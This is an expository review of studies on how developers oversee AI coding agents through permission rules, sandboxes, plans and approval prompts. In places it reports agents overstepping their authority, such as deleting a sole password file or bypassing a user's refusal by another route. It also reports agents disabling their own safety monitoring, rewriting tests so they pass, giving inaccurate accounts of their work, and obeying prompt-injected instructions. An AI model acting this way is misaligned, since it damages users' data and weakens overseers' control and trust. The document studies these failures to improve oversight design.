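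Developers' answers about review depend on how the question is worded. In one survey, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, but 73.9% said elsewhere in the survey that they manually review the agent's changes. Some may review during the run, which could explain part of the gap, but neither figure is a reliable measure of the share of developers who review code.

Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. The researchers did not ask about seniority, company size or choice of agent, so the results cannot show whether, for example, junior developers oversee agents differently from senior ones.

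### Whether developers check everything

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that developers settle for good enough. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting the AI's code without carefully reviewing it. Between August and October 2025, Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, interviewed them afterwards, and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. According to the introduction, experienced developers "validate all agentic outputs", which is hard to reconcile with skimming them.

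The details resolve much of the conflict. Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change. Three others, all working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead the implementation and did not necessarily read its code, but they monitored its decisions and checked what the program did when it ran. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing system. Huang and colleagues accept in their conclusion that developers may not always read the code an agent writes.

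So "validate" covers more than reading the code. Suppose the shop's developer tries a refund in the running program, sees €17.99 and merges the change without opening the code. Huang and colleagues could count this as validation, while Dhanorkar and colleagues would probably call it a shortcut. The interviews also included people who read everything. One participant said they approved every line of serious production code, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Both studies found careful and partial checking, and they differ mainly in which they emphasise.

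The survey of 99 respondents provides little evidence of how common each is. Eleven questions were about the respondent's latest task, including the tools and prompts used and how often the respondent had to change the agent's code, but none of them was about how the respondent had checked the result. Some respondents volunteered that they read everything, but the claim about validating all output is based mostly on the 13 sessions.

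Those sessions probably encouraged developers to work carefully and read changes before merging them, because a researcher was watching, asking questions and having them think aloud. Developers also gave the agent small tasks, which made it much easier to read every change. They gave it a median of 1.8 steps per prompt, and the two whose plans had 70 or more steps never had it carry out more than six at once.

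However, task size cannot explain the difference between the two studies, because the developers in the 2025 interviews also delegated small tasks. Since both studies involved small tasks, they provide little guidance on overseeing an agent that works overnight and delivers thousands of changed lines of code.

Sampling does not explain the difference well either, since both groups of researchers sought out people likely to be good at this. Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had shown an interest in AI projects, received 249 responses, and analysed 99 after removing unqualified people and answers that looked AI-generated. Most of these respondents were enthusiasts. Less committed users may well check less, or they may trust agents less and check more.

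The date matters more for judging whether the results still apply than for explaining why they differ. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that agents have improved since their study and that this may reduce the need to read code line by line. In 2026, 40.2% of respondents let agents run with little monitoring, which would be consistent with such a change. But the two surveys had different questions and respondents, so they cannot establish a trend.

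### What people say and what they do

Nearly all these findings depend on developers describing their own behaviour, and people are not very good at that. Huang and colleagues cite a trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, who randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers estimated that early-2025 tools had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. In the same study, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code. They may have been right, but since they misjudged their speed, they could also have misjudged how thoroughly they read the code.

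The 2026 survey's results call for similar caution. Of the same 107 respondents, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. Some respondents must therefore count something less than careful reading as close attention.

Interviews can reveal how developers check for faults and why, but not what share of the faults they catch, because even honest, observant developers cannot report faults they never noticed.

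Studies based on logs don't rely on developers' memory of what they did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for agents that its customers had built on its models, it could examine only individual tool calls, without seeing how they fitted together. A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

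Judging by the logs, the short tasks in the interviews were fairly typical. Half of the time, Claude Code worked for no more than about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped. The longest one in a thousand stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes three months earlier.

Logs can also show how often something happens, which the survey could not. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt agents, but in the logs, new Claude Code users interrupted only about 5% of these stretches of work and experienced users about 9%. The figures are compatible because someone who interrupts only occasionally still counts toward the survey's 69.2%.

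Logs don't record a person's reasoning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could mean that they click without reading or that nearly all the requests are harmless. A developer who takes ten minutes to answer may have been studying the command or away from their desk. If they review the pull request on another website an hour later, the agent's log looks the same as if nobody had reviewed it.

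Anthropic's results also call for caution because its own model classified the interactions and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, although they compared the classifications with internal data where they could. The company has a commercial interest in the results as well. It published the approval rate in an article defending its decision to let a second model replace most permission prompts.

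Because the researcher knows the right response in advance, an experiment can measure whether people catch errors and dangerous requests, which interviews and logs cannot. Researchers usually insert a seeded fault, a known error or dangerous request, and record whether the person stops it. Repeating this with many people gives a catch rate, the share of such faults that a check stops. In one such experiment, reported by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command in a permission prompt, and 13.6% of them rejected it. Those who approved it presumably thought they had done nothing wrong, so an interview would not have revealed the mistake.

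The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they did not know which behaviour was under study. They also worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, which might have made them less careful. The 13.6% catch rate therefore applies to paid testers in an artificial setting. Developers protecting their own company's database could do considerably better or, after months of harmless prompts, even worse.

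## Setting limits before the agent starts

Limits set before a run starts do not depend on a person spotting one dangerous command among fifty harmless ones. Developers set them with permission rules, sandboxes and instruction files. The agent's harness enforces permission rules and the operating system enforces sandboxes, but nothing enforces instruction files.

### How each limit works

A permission rule specifies how to handle a kind of action. In Claude Code, the options are allow, ask or deny. Before executing a tool call that the model requests, the harness checks it against the rules. This check is reliable, but it considers only the wording of a command, not its effects. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes the project. Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing all commands.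 Claude Code ignores it in the mode where a second model reviews actions, because the rule would let commands skip that review.

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that uses features of Linux and macOS to confine the agent's commands and any programs those commands start. They can change files only in the project's folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that restricts which sites they can contact and prompts the user about new ones. Both restrictions are necessary. An agent that obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a web page could send out the developer's secret keys if the network were open, and could break out of the sandbox to gain network access if the file system were open.

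This sandbox covers shell commands, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that the agent's file-editing tools and connections to outside services still run directly on the developer's machine unless the developer isolates the whole program. The agent can also do harm through the access the sandbox permits. An agent that can write to the project's folder can damage the project, and one that can contact a website can leak data to it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), failures along permitted network routes were among those that led Anthropic to revise its own designs.

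Written limits change what agents do, but they do not guarantee compliance. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, consider relying on an instruction file "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". In *Overeager Coding Agents*, however, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that stating the limits made a difference. They gave agents harmless tasks in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was authorised to do. In the paired tests, Claude Code never exceeded its authority with the statement but did so 17.1% of the time without it.

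### One command, three limits

Suppose the shop's agent needs to reload the test database before running the test suite. The instruction file says to use the test database and never the live one, so the model requests the script called "reload test data". The developer added an allow rule for that script months ago, so the harness runs it without prompting for approval. The script reads the database's address from a settings file, where a colleague has left the address of the live database.

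So far, neither the model nor the harness could easily have detected a problem, because the request complied with the instruction file and the developer had allowed that exact command. But the sandbox has no open route to the live database, so the connection fails and the customer records survive.

The sandbox would not have stopped the agent from rewriting the refund test to expect €18.00, because the test is in the project folder, where the agent needs write access. Without further limits, the only protection is a sentence in the instruction file. The developer could add a permission rule against editing payment tests. A script could still bypass a rule that covers only the file-editing tool, so the developer would also have to make those files read-only in the sandbox.

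### What developers set up

All 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues agreed that agents need constraining, but they put very different amounts of work into it. One kept extending a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Another called the instruction file "the most important asset" and constantly revised it. A third used the default mode and had not "messed around with the configurations too much".

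Several participants felt that they had little control over how the agent worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to participants' habit of steering agents mostly through individual prompts rather than lasting instructions. In some cases, participants did have little control. One developer, for example, used an agent that another team had set up and had no say in which model it ran on.

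The means are widely available. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. The trouble is what people do with them. Anthropic published three figures on Claude Code in August 2026:

- As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created at least one allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules like the one for Python. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or of those with a rule. On the first reading, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. On the second, about a quarter of all users did.
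- 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The figure combines a drastic step with a fairly ordinary one.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. This counts sessions and not people, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. Some may have run inside a sandbox, where skipping the prompts is much less reckless.

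Users who write broad rules could easily also want the finer control over permissions that 56.1% of respondents asked for in the survey by Salerno and colleagues. A broad rule stops the agent's permission requests immediately, while a narrow one requires the user to guess which commands the agent will need next week.

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts without giving the agent unrestricted access. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use. A plausible reason is that commands need approval less often when they cannot reach anything valuable. The figure does not show whether sandboxing reduced harm.

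### When people write their own rules

Rules about shell commands are hard to write well, so people might do better with rules about consequences, such as spending money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions beyond those tasks, such as when the assistant tried to buy a lounge pass or read private messages.

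One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the person to decide on the other ten, including every one in which the agent overreached. The third group first set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

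| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

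The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", while 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". Most overreach therefore led to a prompt asking the person to decide, and people approved two thirds of those prompts. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, people had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

Every scripted action in the private-information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without holding up any of the day's tasks. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they did not know which cases the rule would cover.

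It is less clear why this group approved more of the prompts than the others. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which removed some likely refusals from the count. That cannot explain the full difference, because the group blocked less overreach even with the automatic refusals included. Perhaps people who have just written rules assume that the system is already protecting them, but the experiment could not test this. This group did not feel less in control than the other groups.

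The participants had no real money or data at stake, and some of the overreach was arguably welcome. For instance, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan also added people to the own-rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar among the 94 people from the randomised phase. Developers might write better rules because they know what commands do, but Anthropic's figures on Python rules give little reason to expect this.

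Real rules of this kind could also fail when actions are miscategorized, a problem the experiment avoided because Yan had fixed the category of every action in advance. In a separate test, a model sorted real tools into categories from their descriptions, and a simulated "never" rule then missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### The trade-off in permission systems

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions for agents. Between them, the systems aimed for little effort from the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not rely on a model's judgment, but none fully achieved all three. Anyone can write a rule in everyday English, but a model usually has to interpret it, and people have to learn how to write rules that a computer can check exactly. Only six of the 21 clearly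 let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, of which only Codex is mainly for programming. Users often had to choose between answering many prompts and relying on a model's review that they could barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, an action set to "Needs approval" sometimes went ahead without the user being asked. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users could not withdraw a session's access to a folder after granting it. Codex's automatic review was more transparent and was off by default. The companies may have changed these details since.

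### Learning rules from past decisions

If people write poor rules, software could try to learn better ones from their decisions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that does this. After each approval or refusal, a small statistical model updates its estimate of whether the developer would be happy for similar actions to go ahead without being asked. The model uses 13 features, such as the size of the change, the number of earlier refusals and whether the file is security-sensitive. In the demonstration, the agent silently carried out actions that scored above 0.90, carried out those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for later inspection, and asked the developer about anything lower. It checks fixed limits, such as a protected folder, before it calculates the score.

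In a small test with a simulated cautious developer, a separate model classified four of 11 edits as needing the developer's approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about two of the four. It made two changes to the inputs that functions accept without asking, although the file explicitly told it to ask first. The test was a single run without real developers, and only Hedwig had simulated decisions to learn from, so the result doesn't establish which approach is better.

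Salerno and colleagues object to treating past approvals as preferences, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. In their survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Software that learns from their clicks could wrongly treat careless approvals as a sign of trust.

In the test, Hedwig treated an approval rate of at least 90% for past actions as a sign that a developer wanted fewer questions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so a typical user would pass that threshold whether or not they read what they approved. Shukla and colleagues provide some protection by having Hedwig also account for how carefully a developer reviews changes, and by letting the developer withdraw trust for one kind of change without erasing everything else it has learned.

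### Permitted actions that nobody asked for

Even a well-written rule can allow actions outside the task a developer has in mind, because it covers what an agent may do in general. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, without breaking any rule.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses the term "effective mandate" for what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. Deleting a failing test just to finish the task exceeds it. So would rewriting the shop's refund test to expect the wrong amount, even though the agent needs edit access to tests for other work.

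Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios to measure how often agents exceed their authority. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted that file. Across the scenarios, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The same model's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in, which suggests that developers should examine the software around the model as closely as the model itself.

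*SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, found that agents overstepped in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Both benchmarks use situations designed to tempt agents, so neither measures how often agents overstep in everyday work. Outside benchmarks, OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

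A refusal can be as ambiguous as a permission. If the shop's developer rejects a command that would empty a database table, they may mean "don't use that command" or "leave the data alone". An agent that then deletes the records one by one follows the first instruction but violates the second.

Agents are designed to look for another route when an action fails or is blocked, and developers often want this. Anthropic reports that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. But the other route can be worse. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated approver, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked it. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could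 not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

### Consequences for design

Developers should put any limit that must hold into a permission rule or the sandbox, and keep the instruction file for preferences. Tools can show which kind of rule a developer is setting. For example, when a developer types a rule in plain words, Hedwig shows whether it will enforce the rule as a fixed limit or pass it to the model as guidance, and waits for confirmation.

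Many developers never change the defaults, so vendors should make them narrow. Some are easy to choose, since 61.7% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of administrator rights. The settings should be stored where the agent cannot change them, or it could loosen its own limits.

Before saving a rule, the tool should show what the rule would allow. A developer about to allow every Python command would then see that this allows almost anything. Yan suggests a similar preview for "ask", with examples of the actions that would trigger prompts and an estimate of how many there would be. After several similar approvals, the tool could propose a narrow rule, such as allowing one script to use one test database. If the developer has to confirm the rule, repeated approvals given out of fatigue don't become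 a standing permission without the developer noticing.

Permissions should also expire. Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" clicks and session-wide permissions keep widening an agent's limits, with no systematic way to narrow them again. If the shop's developer gives the agent access to the live database for one job, the tool could revoke it when that job ends.

When a developer rejects an action, the tool could prompt them to specify whether to block only that command or any command with the same result. Claude Code's automated approver already has rules based on results, which forbid sending secrets outside the company whatever command the agent uses. But these rules rely on a model's prediction of whether an action would have that result, so cutting off access through the sandbox is safer where possible.

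Developers can also state the limits of the task in the request, as in "Fix the refund calculation and leave the tests alone." Such statements take a few seconds to type, and they kept Claude Code within the stated limits in Qu and colleagues' paired tests.

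## Agreeing on a plan

Limits rule out some actions, but they do not determine how the agent will do the job. An agent told to "fix the refund calculation and leave the tests alone" could still choose among several repairs, including one that breaks the card fees. Many developers therefore work out a plan with the agent before it edits anything, when they can change course with a sentence or two instead of a rewrite.

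### How developers plan with an agent

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often disputed the agent's draft plan. They asked, for example, why it needed two classes or why the folders were laid out a certain way, and then had the agent revise the plan. One developer had learned to do this after leaving the agent alone with a project. It made an important technical decision in one part and, a few hours later, a different one in another part.

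Participants also split large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. If the shop wanted a new returns page, calculating the refund could be one piece and displaying it another. A small piece involves changing fewer files and leaves the agent fewer decisions to make. When explaining didn't work, one participant wrote the central part of the code, "the crux of it", and left the rest to the agent.

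Of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues watched, 11 controlled the design through a plan. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. In the accompanying survey, 28 responses described agents as suitable for following well-defined plans and two as unsuitable. For high-level planning, such as designing a system's architecture, 13 described them as suitable and 23 as unsuitable. In 2025, then, these developers trusted agents more to carry out a plan than to make one, though better models may have changed that since.

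### A vague plan and a precise one

For the failing refund test, the shop's developer could approve a vague plan: "Find out why the refund test fails, fix the rounding and run the tests." A precise plan might read:

1. List every part of the code that uses the shared rounding function.
2. Leave that function and all existing tests unchanged.
3. Write a separate function for refunds that rounds to the nearest cent, so that €17.991 becomes €17.99.
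4. Run the whole test suite. If any other test fails, stop and report it.

The vague plan leaves the agent to decide whether to change the shared function, whether it may edit the tests, and what to do if something else breaks. The precise plan settles all three, but the agent still has to write the code and decide what happens when a price falls on exactly half a cent.

But a precise plan requires someone to explore the code first, because the developer can write step 2 only after learning that the card fees depend on the shared function. Step 3 may also rule out a better solution. The shop presumably has a record of what the customer paid, so it could refund that amount without rounding anything, but an agent that follows the plan faithfully won't try this.

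Interview participants did not always know in advance how much detail an agent needed. One described asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent might build in a stop of fixed length, whereas an experienced programmer would let the user set the length. Others overcompensated by giving unneeded detail, such as specifying Python when that was obvious.

Some developers also struggled to put their intent into words. One compared writing a prompt to constructing a coherent story in about 15 seconds, with only fragments of it in mind. At some point, explaining the task also takes longer than doing it.

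### Writing the specification first

In spec-driven development, the plan is a lasting document. The developer and the agent first write a specification of what the software must do, and the agent then works from it. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro typically prescribe a specification, a design and a list of tasks. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, compared these prescriptions with what people do in practice. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active public repositories.

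Most of the toolmakers wanted specifications to describe what to build but not how to build it. For example, a specification should include "A refund equals the amount the customer paid" but not the name of a rounding function. However, the researchers estimated that 77.6% of the specifications in the repositories contained implementation details. Users added these details when they doubted the agent's ability or when the agent had no way to get information about something, such as an internal system. Implementation details probably go out of date sooner than descriptions of intended behaviour, because programmers rename functions even when the intended behaviour stays the same.

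A specification is useful for oversight only if someone reads it. Most of the interviewed tool users read specifications partially or had other agents review them. Those who read them in full typically worked in organisations where teams reviewed specifications together. Skipping the review is risky when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests. If the shop's specification wrongly required refunds to be rounded up, the code would refund €18.00, and the test would pass because it was written to check for €18.00.

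One team on Reddit reported that spec-driven runs took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The team could not prove that the code was any better. Most interviewees found agents more reliable with specifications, but they could not separate this from the effect of improved models. Practitioners commonly skipped specifications for small tasks and bug fixes, so the refund repair would probably not get one.

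A specification does not ensure that people understand the resulting code. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university course in which agents helped students produce more, but the students tended to continue without fully understanding the code.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come more from making the developer think through the goal than from giving the agent a document. They propose testing this by having some developers write a specification that the agent never sees. If those developers did just as well, a short discussion before the run might be enough.

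### Why users reject plans but not permission prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic presents this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since a plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, while a permission prompt may come after dozens of others that day.

But plans may also need changing more often than the routine commands in most permission prompts, because a plan combines many decisions and a user may reject it over any one of them. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual decisions in both prompts and plans. The chance of at least one objection to a plan with 16 independent decisions is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. The same level of attention could therefore produce both figures. Real decisions vary more than this, but the gap alone does not prove that people read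 plans more carefully.

Rejecting a plan may just continue the discussion, while rejecting a command delays work already under way. People who ask for a plan have also often chosen to be involved, whereas permission prompts go to people who would rather not be interrupted.

Users refuse to approve 39% of plans as they stand, but this figure doesn't measure how carefully they read the other 61%, or whether they reject the right ones. To find out, researchers would have to test people on plans with deliberately added faults.

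### Whether people notice a bad plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came close to doing this. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, three of which came with a flawed plan. One group could edit the plans, another could correct each action during execution, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

Few people noticed the flaws. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% said they distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the group and task. Being able to edit did not significantly improve people's judgment of these plans. He et al. think the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request, which made them look plausible.

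The table shows how often the assistant achieved the correct result in three of the tasks, and on average across all six.

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed: both exchanges in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
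| Average of all six | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it missed the second currency exchange unless someone split the step, which few people did. For the alarm, the plan was already right, and editing it made the results worse. For the trip, the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, so people could help only by correcting its actions.

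He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning. Their evidence is thin, because involvement in execution significantly improved the results of only one task, and that analysis excluded cases in which editing had made the plan worse. The assistant also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and the participants were not programmers working on their own code. Developers may well be better at spotting a bad plan, but the experiment gives no reason to assume they will spot one just because they are asked to approve it.

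### Treating the plan as a record of the work

A good plan does not guarantee a good result. In the same experiment, the assistant was wrong in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a top-rated plan. Yet five developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues relied heavily on the plan when reviewing what an agent had done. One said "I don't care what it does in between" and looked only at the plan and the end result.

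This shortcut saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent followed the plan. In the shop's original run, the agent rightly dropped its first plan when the card-fee test failed. A developer who had read only that plan would be wrong about how the shop calculates card fees.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely agents follow plans, using 21,120 runs with four models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a new test, repair it, and check the repair. The researchers scored each run on three measures between 0 and 1:

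- coverage, the share of planned phases that the agent carried out
- order, the share of planned phases that it carried out in the right sequence
- fidelity, which falls when the agent adds kinds of work that are not in the plan

The overall score is the geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3). An agent that finds the code, repairs it and stops has skipped two of the four phases. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall.

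Three of the four models tended to skip reproducing the fault. Scores were 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems. One likely reason is that file contents and error messages pile up during a run and crowd out the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped agents solve more problems.

Following the plan more closely did not always improve results. One model mostly skipped the reproduction phase on easier problems, where it was less necessary. Leaving a phase out of the plan could hurt performance more than giving the agent no plan. The study has limited bearing on plans that people approve, because every agent received a generic plan in its standing instructions. The models tested, which included GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, are much less capable than those developers use now.

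Reports from users are closer to everyday practice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit. In 11.5% of them, the agent had departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. This is a share of complaints, so it does not show how often agents depart from plans. Failures to follow instructions or plans, a broader category, fell from 31.4% of reports in January 2025 to 20.7% in June 2026. Agents may have improved, or people may have begun to complain more about other problems, such as agents that keep running without making progress.

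Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions and likewise found that problems became less frequent overall. But violated constraints and agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share of the remaining problems, which is bad for anyone who relies on the plan and the closing message. The researchers counted a problem only when the developer objected, so they missed the unnoticed departures that make this reliance dangerous.

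### Consequences for design

After a run, the tool should show where the agent departed from the approved plan. For the refund repair, it could report that the agent left the shared function unchanged and added a new one because the card-fee test had failed. It should base the comparison on the changed files and executed commands, not on the agent's summary.

Some departures from the plan are acceptable, so the tool should distinguish an openly revised plan from a silent change. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a scoring method in which a model lists each departure from the original plan until the agent announces a new plan, then judges the later steps against the new plan. The overseer could then concentrate on the unexplained departures.

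*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) presents LivePlan, a system that detects when an agent is drifting from its plan during a run and steers it back. Plan violations were common in ordinary runs but largely disappeared from the finished runs with LivePlan. But steering should not force an agent to continue with a bad plan. If the card-fee test fails, the agent should be able to propose a revision, and the developer should be able to change the plan without starting again.

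Some parts of a plan are limits. When the developer approves "leave all existing tests unchanged", the tool could turn that into a permission rule for the rest of the run.

Plans should also be easier to judge. Agarwal and colleagues recommend putting the intended behaviour first and having a person write or approve the criteria for a correct result, even if the agent writes everything else. For the shop, the criterion could be one line saying that customers get back exactly what they paid. The tool could also list the decisions the plan leaves open, such as whether the agent may change code that other parts of the shop use. That question would have drawn the developer's attention to the card fees before the first edit.

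## Approving single actions, by a person or a second model

Even when a plan sets the approach, the agent still chooses the commands. A permission prompt lets the overseer stop a command before it takes effect, which matters most when nobody could undo the damage. This works only if the overseer can tell from the prompt what the command will do and is still paying attention after answering many other prompts. People often fail at both, and vendors now hand most of these decisions to a second model.

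### What triggers a prompt and what the answer allows

Unlike Claude Code in manual mode, Codex lets the agent work freely in a sandbox and asks for approval only when an action needs to leave it. According to *Auto-review*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, the triggers include a command that needs wider access, a blocked network request, an edit outside the permitted folders and a visit to a new website. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval.

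The prompt usually shows the text of the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex. The user had asked the agent to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word with sed, a text-editing program, and searched the file for the result. The user had to work out from the script that a single word would change.

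One of the possible answers was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", which turns a decision about one file into a standing rule that would presumably let the agent edit other files the same way without asking. Even an answer that covers only one action can allow more than the overseer realises. For example, approving the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

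### Why a command reveals little about its effects

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, illustrate the difficulty with two projects. In both, the user asks the agent to delete the files left over from the last build and rebuild the program, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". A file in each project defines what "clean" does. The approval prompt would look the same in both projects, although "clean" deletes only the leftover files in one and deletes the source code and the record of all past changes in the other.

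An approval prompt for the shop's "reload test data" script would likewise have shown the script's harmless-sounding name but not the database address in the settings file, so a developer could have read the whole prompt and still approved a run that would lose the customer records.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. In 105 of the reports, the way users approved actions contributed to the problem. Users had let actions through automatically in 80 reports, and the approval prompt had not given them enough information to decide in 31, with some reports counted in both groups.

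Rules that match the text of a command have the same weakness, and they contributed to the incidents in 52 reports. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover the files, 40% described at least some permanent loss.

People are more likely to post about failures than about uneventful sessions, so these counts do not show how often prompts fail. The 31 cases may also be an undercount, because someone who approved a harmless-looking command might blame the agent and not mention the prompt.

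### How closely people read prompts

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. This is sensible, but it only works if dangerous commands are easy to recognize, and commands such as "make clean" and "python3 setup.py" can be dangerous without looking so.

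Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar permission prompts. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike. Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code does not by itself show that reviewers are fatigued. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex's automated approver, which is not subject to fatigue, allows around 99% of the requests that reach it. Careful and careless reviewers differ mainly in how they handle the few harmful requests.

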